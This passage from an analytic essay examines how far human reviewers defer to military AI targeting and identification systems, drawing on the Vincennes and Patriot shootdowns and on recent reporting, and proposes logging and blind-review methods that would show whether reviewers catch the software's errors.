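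Later reporting includes a case in which a human reviewer caught a mistake in the data. In February 2025 the Associated Press quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had found a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, attached to several people's profiles. It was the only item in their files that seemed incriminating, and it turned out to be a list of at least 1,000 students taking exams. Nobody outside the military knows how often officers caught such mistakes.

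### Reports from current wars

Much of the public information about AI in other current wars is little help in understanding how people respond to advice. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that release force without human approval in the last stage of an attack. If the reports are right, nobody is there to accept or reject advice at that stage, so the reports are evidence about autonomous weapons rather than AI advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mention that Ukraine also uses facial recognition to identify possible war criminals. This is a confirmed military use of AI in the broad sense, but the output goes to investigators rather than to someone deciding whether to fire.

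Official statements about human review also need careful reading. The Pentagon official's assurance to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop describes a rule, but not how long the human has to decide, what information he sees besides the recommendation, or how often he rejects it. Hawley similarly argues that the American requirement for "positive human control" over automated air defences came to mean little more than having somebody at the console.

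Bode argues that concentrating on the person at the end of the process also draws attention away from earlier decisions about data. In the Tornado case, other people had already decided how broadly to define a missile before the crew had their minute. But Bode is arguing in general terms, and she does not establish how much influence early choices have in any particular army today.

### What cases cannot show

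Inquiries are usually held after disasters, so the public record is full of decisions that went wrong. If software labels a tripod as a launcher and an analyst rejects the label, no report will mention it. Nobody has published how many false missile tracks Patriot crews correctly ignored in 2003. Without that number, we cannot work out from the two shootdowns how often crews deferred to the software when it was wrong. They could have accepted two false tracks out of two, or two out of 200.

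The Vincennes inquiry includes rare data on ordinary days. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 warnings to aircraft, only two of them to commercial flights. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf area each week. Not all came near an American ship, but crews evidently let a great many airliners pass without challenging them. Flight 655 alone would give a much worse impression of how well these crews identified aircraft.

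Researchers also cannot rerun a disaster without the machine. The best comparison for the Vincennes is the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, whose captain watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. Some of his crew thought it was a commercial flight. This suggests that people could read the situation correctly with the information available. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not heading towards it, so the two captains may have judged differently because of their circumstances rather than how they used their equipment.

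Witnesses do not reliably remember what a machine displayed. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft at around 7,800 feet and diving as the missiles were launched. In fact, it fell through that altitude as wreckage, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Three other people on watch supported the petty officer's belief that it had been descending. Without the tapes, the inquiry could easily have concluded that Aegis had given the crew wrong data, and people would now cite the case as a reason not to trust such systems. The pilots in the cockpit experiments also "remembered" evidence that had never been on their screens.

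Even the tapes were incomplete, preserving the radar data but not what the captain and his air adviser did at their own consoles. Investigators could establish that the correct altitude was available, but they could not tell from the tapes what either man had looked at. The full Patriot inquiries are classified, so outsiders depend on summaries.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful log would cover every recommendation, including those that people rejected, because human judgement makes the most difference in those cases. For each recommendation, it should record what the software displayed, the confidence level it reported, what other evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided.

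Approval rates would still not show whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets and is right about 900. One reviewer rejects 100 at random, and another rejects exactly the 100 that are wrong. Both approve 90 per cent, but the first approves about 90 of the mistakes and the second approves none. To tell the reviewers apart, an army would have to find out who the people really were in a sample of both approved and rejected recommendations. It could not rely on assessments of the approved targets after the strikes, because troops sometimes count the dead as fighters without good evidence.

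An army could also find out what its analysts would have decided without the software. It could remove the recommendation from some of the same files and give them to a second group of analysts who had not seen them. If the second group rejected many targets that the first had approved, the recommendation had probably influenced the first group. The army could also mix in a few files with known errors, at a stage where no strike could follow, and count how often reviewers caught the errors.

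Finally, investigators would need the orders in force at the time, including any daily quota, the permitted number of civilian deaths and the time allowed for each review. If reviewers began approving targets faster on the day a quota rose, and the software had not changed, the quota would be a better explanation than trust in the software. If they slowed down after learning that the software had made a serious mistake, and the quota had not changed, that would suggest that trust had affected how fast they approved targets. Armed forces could let an independent inspector with security clearance examine such records without making them public.
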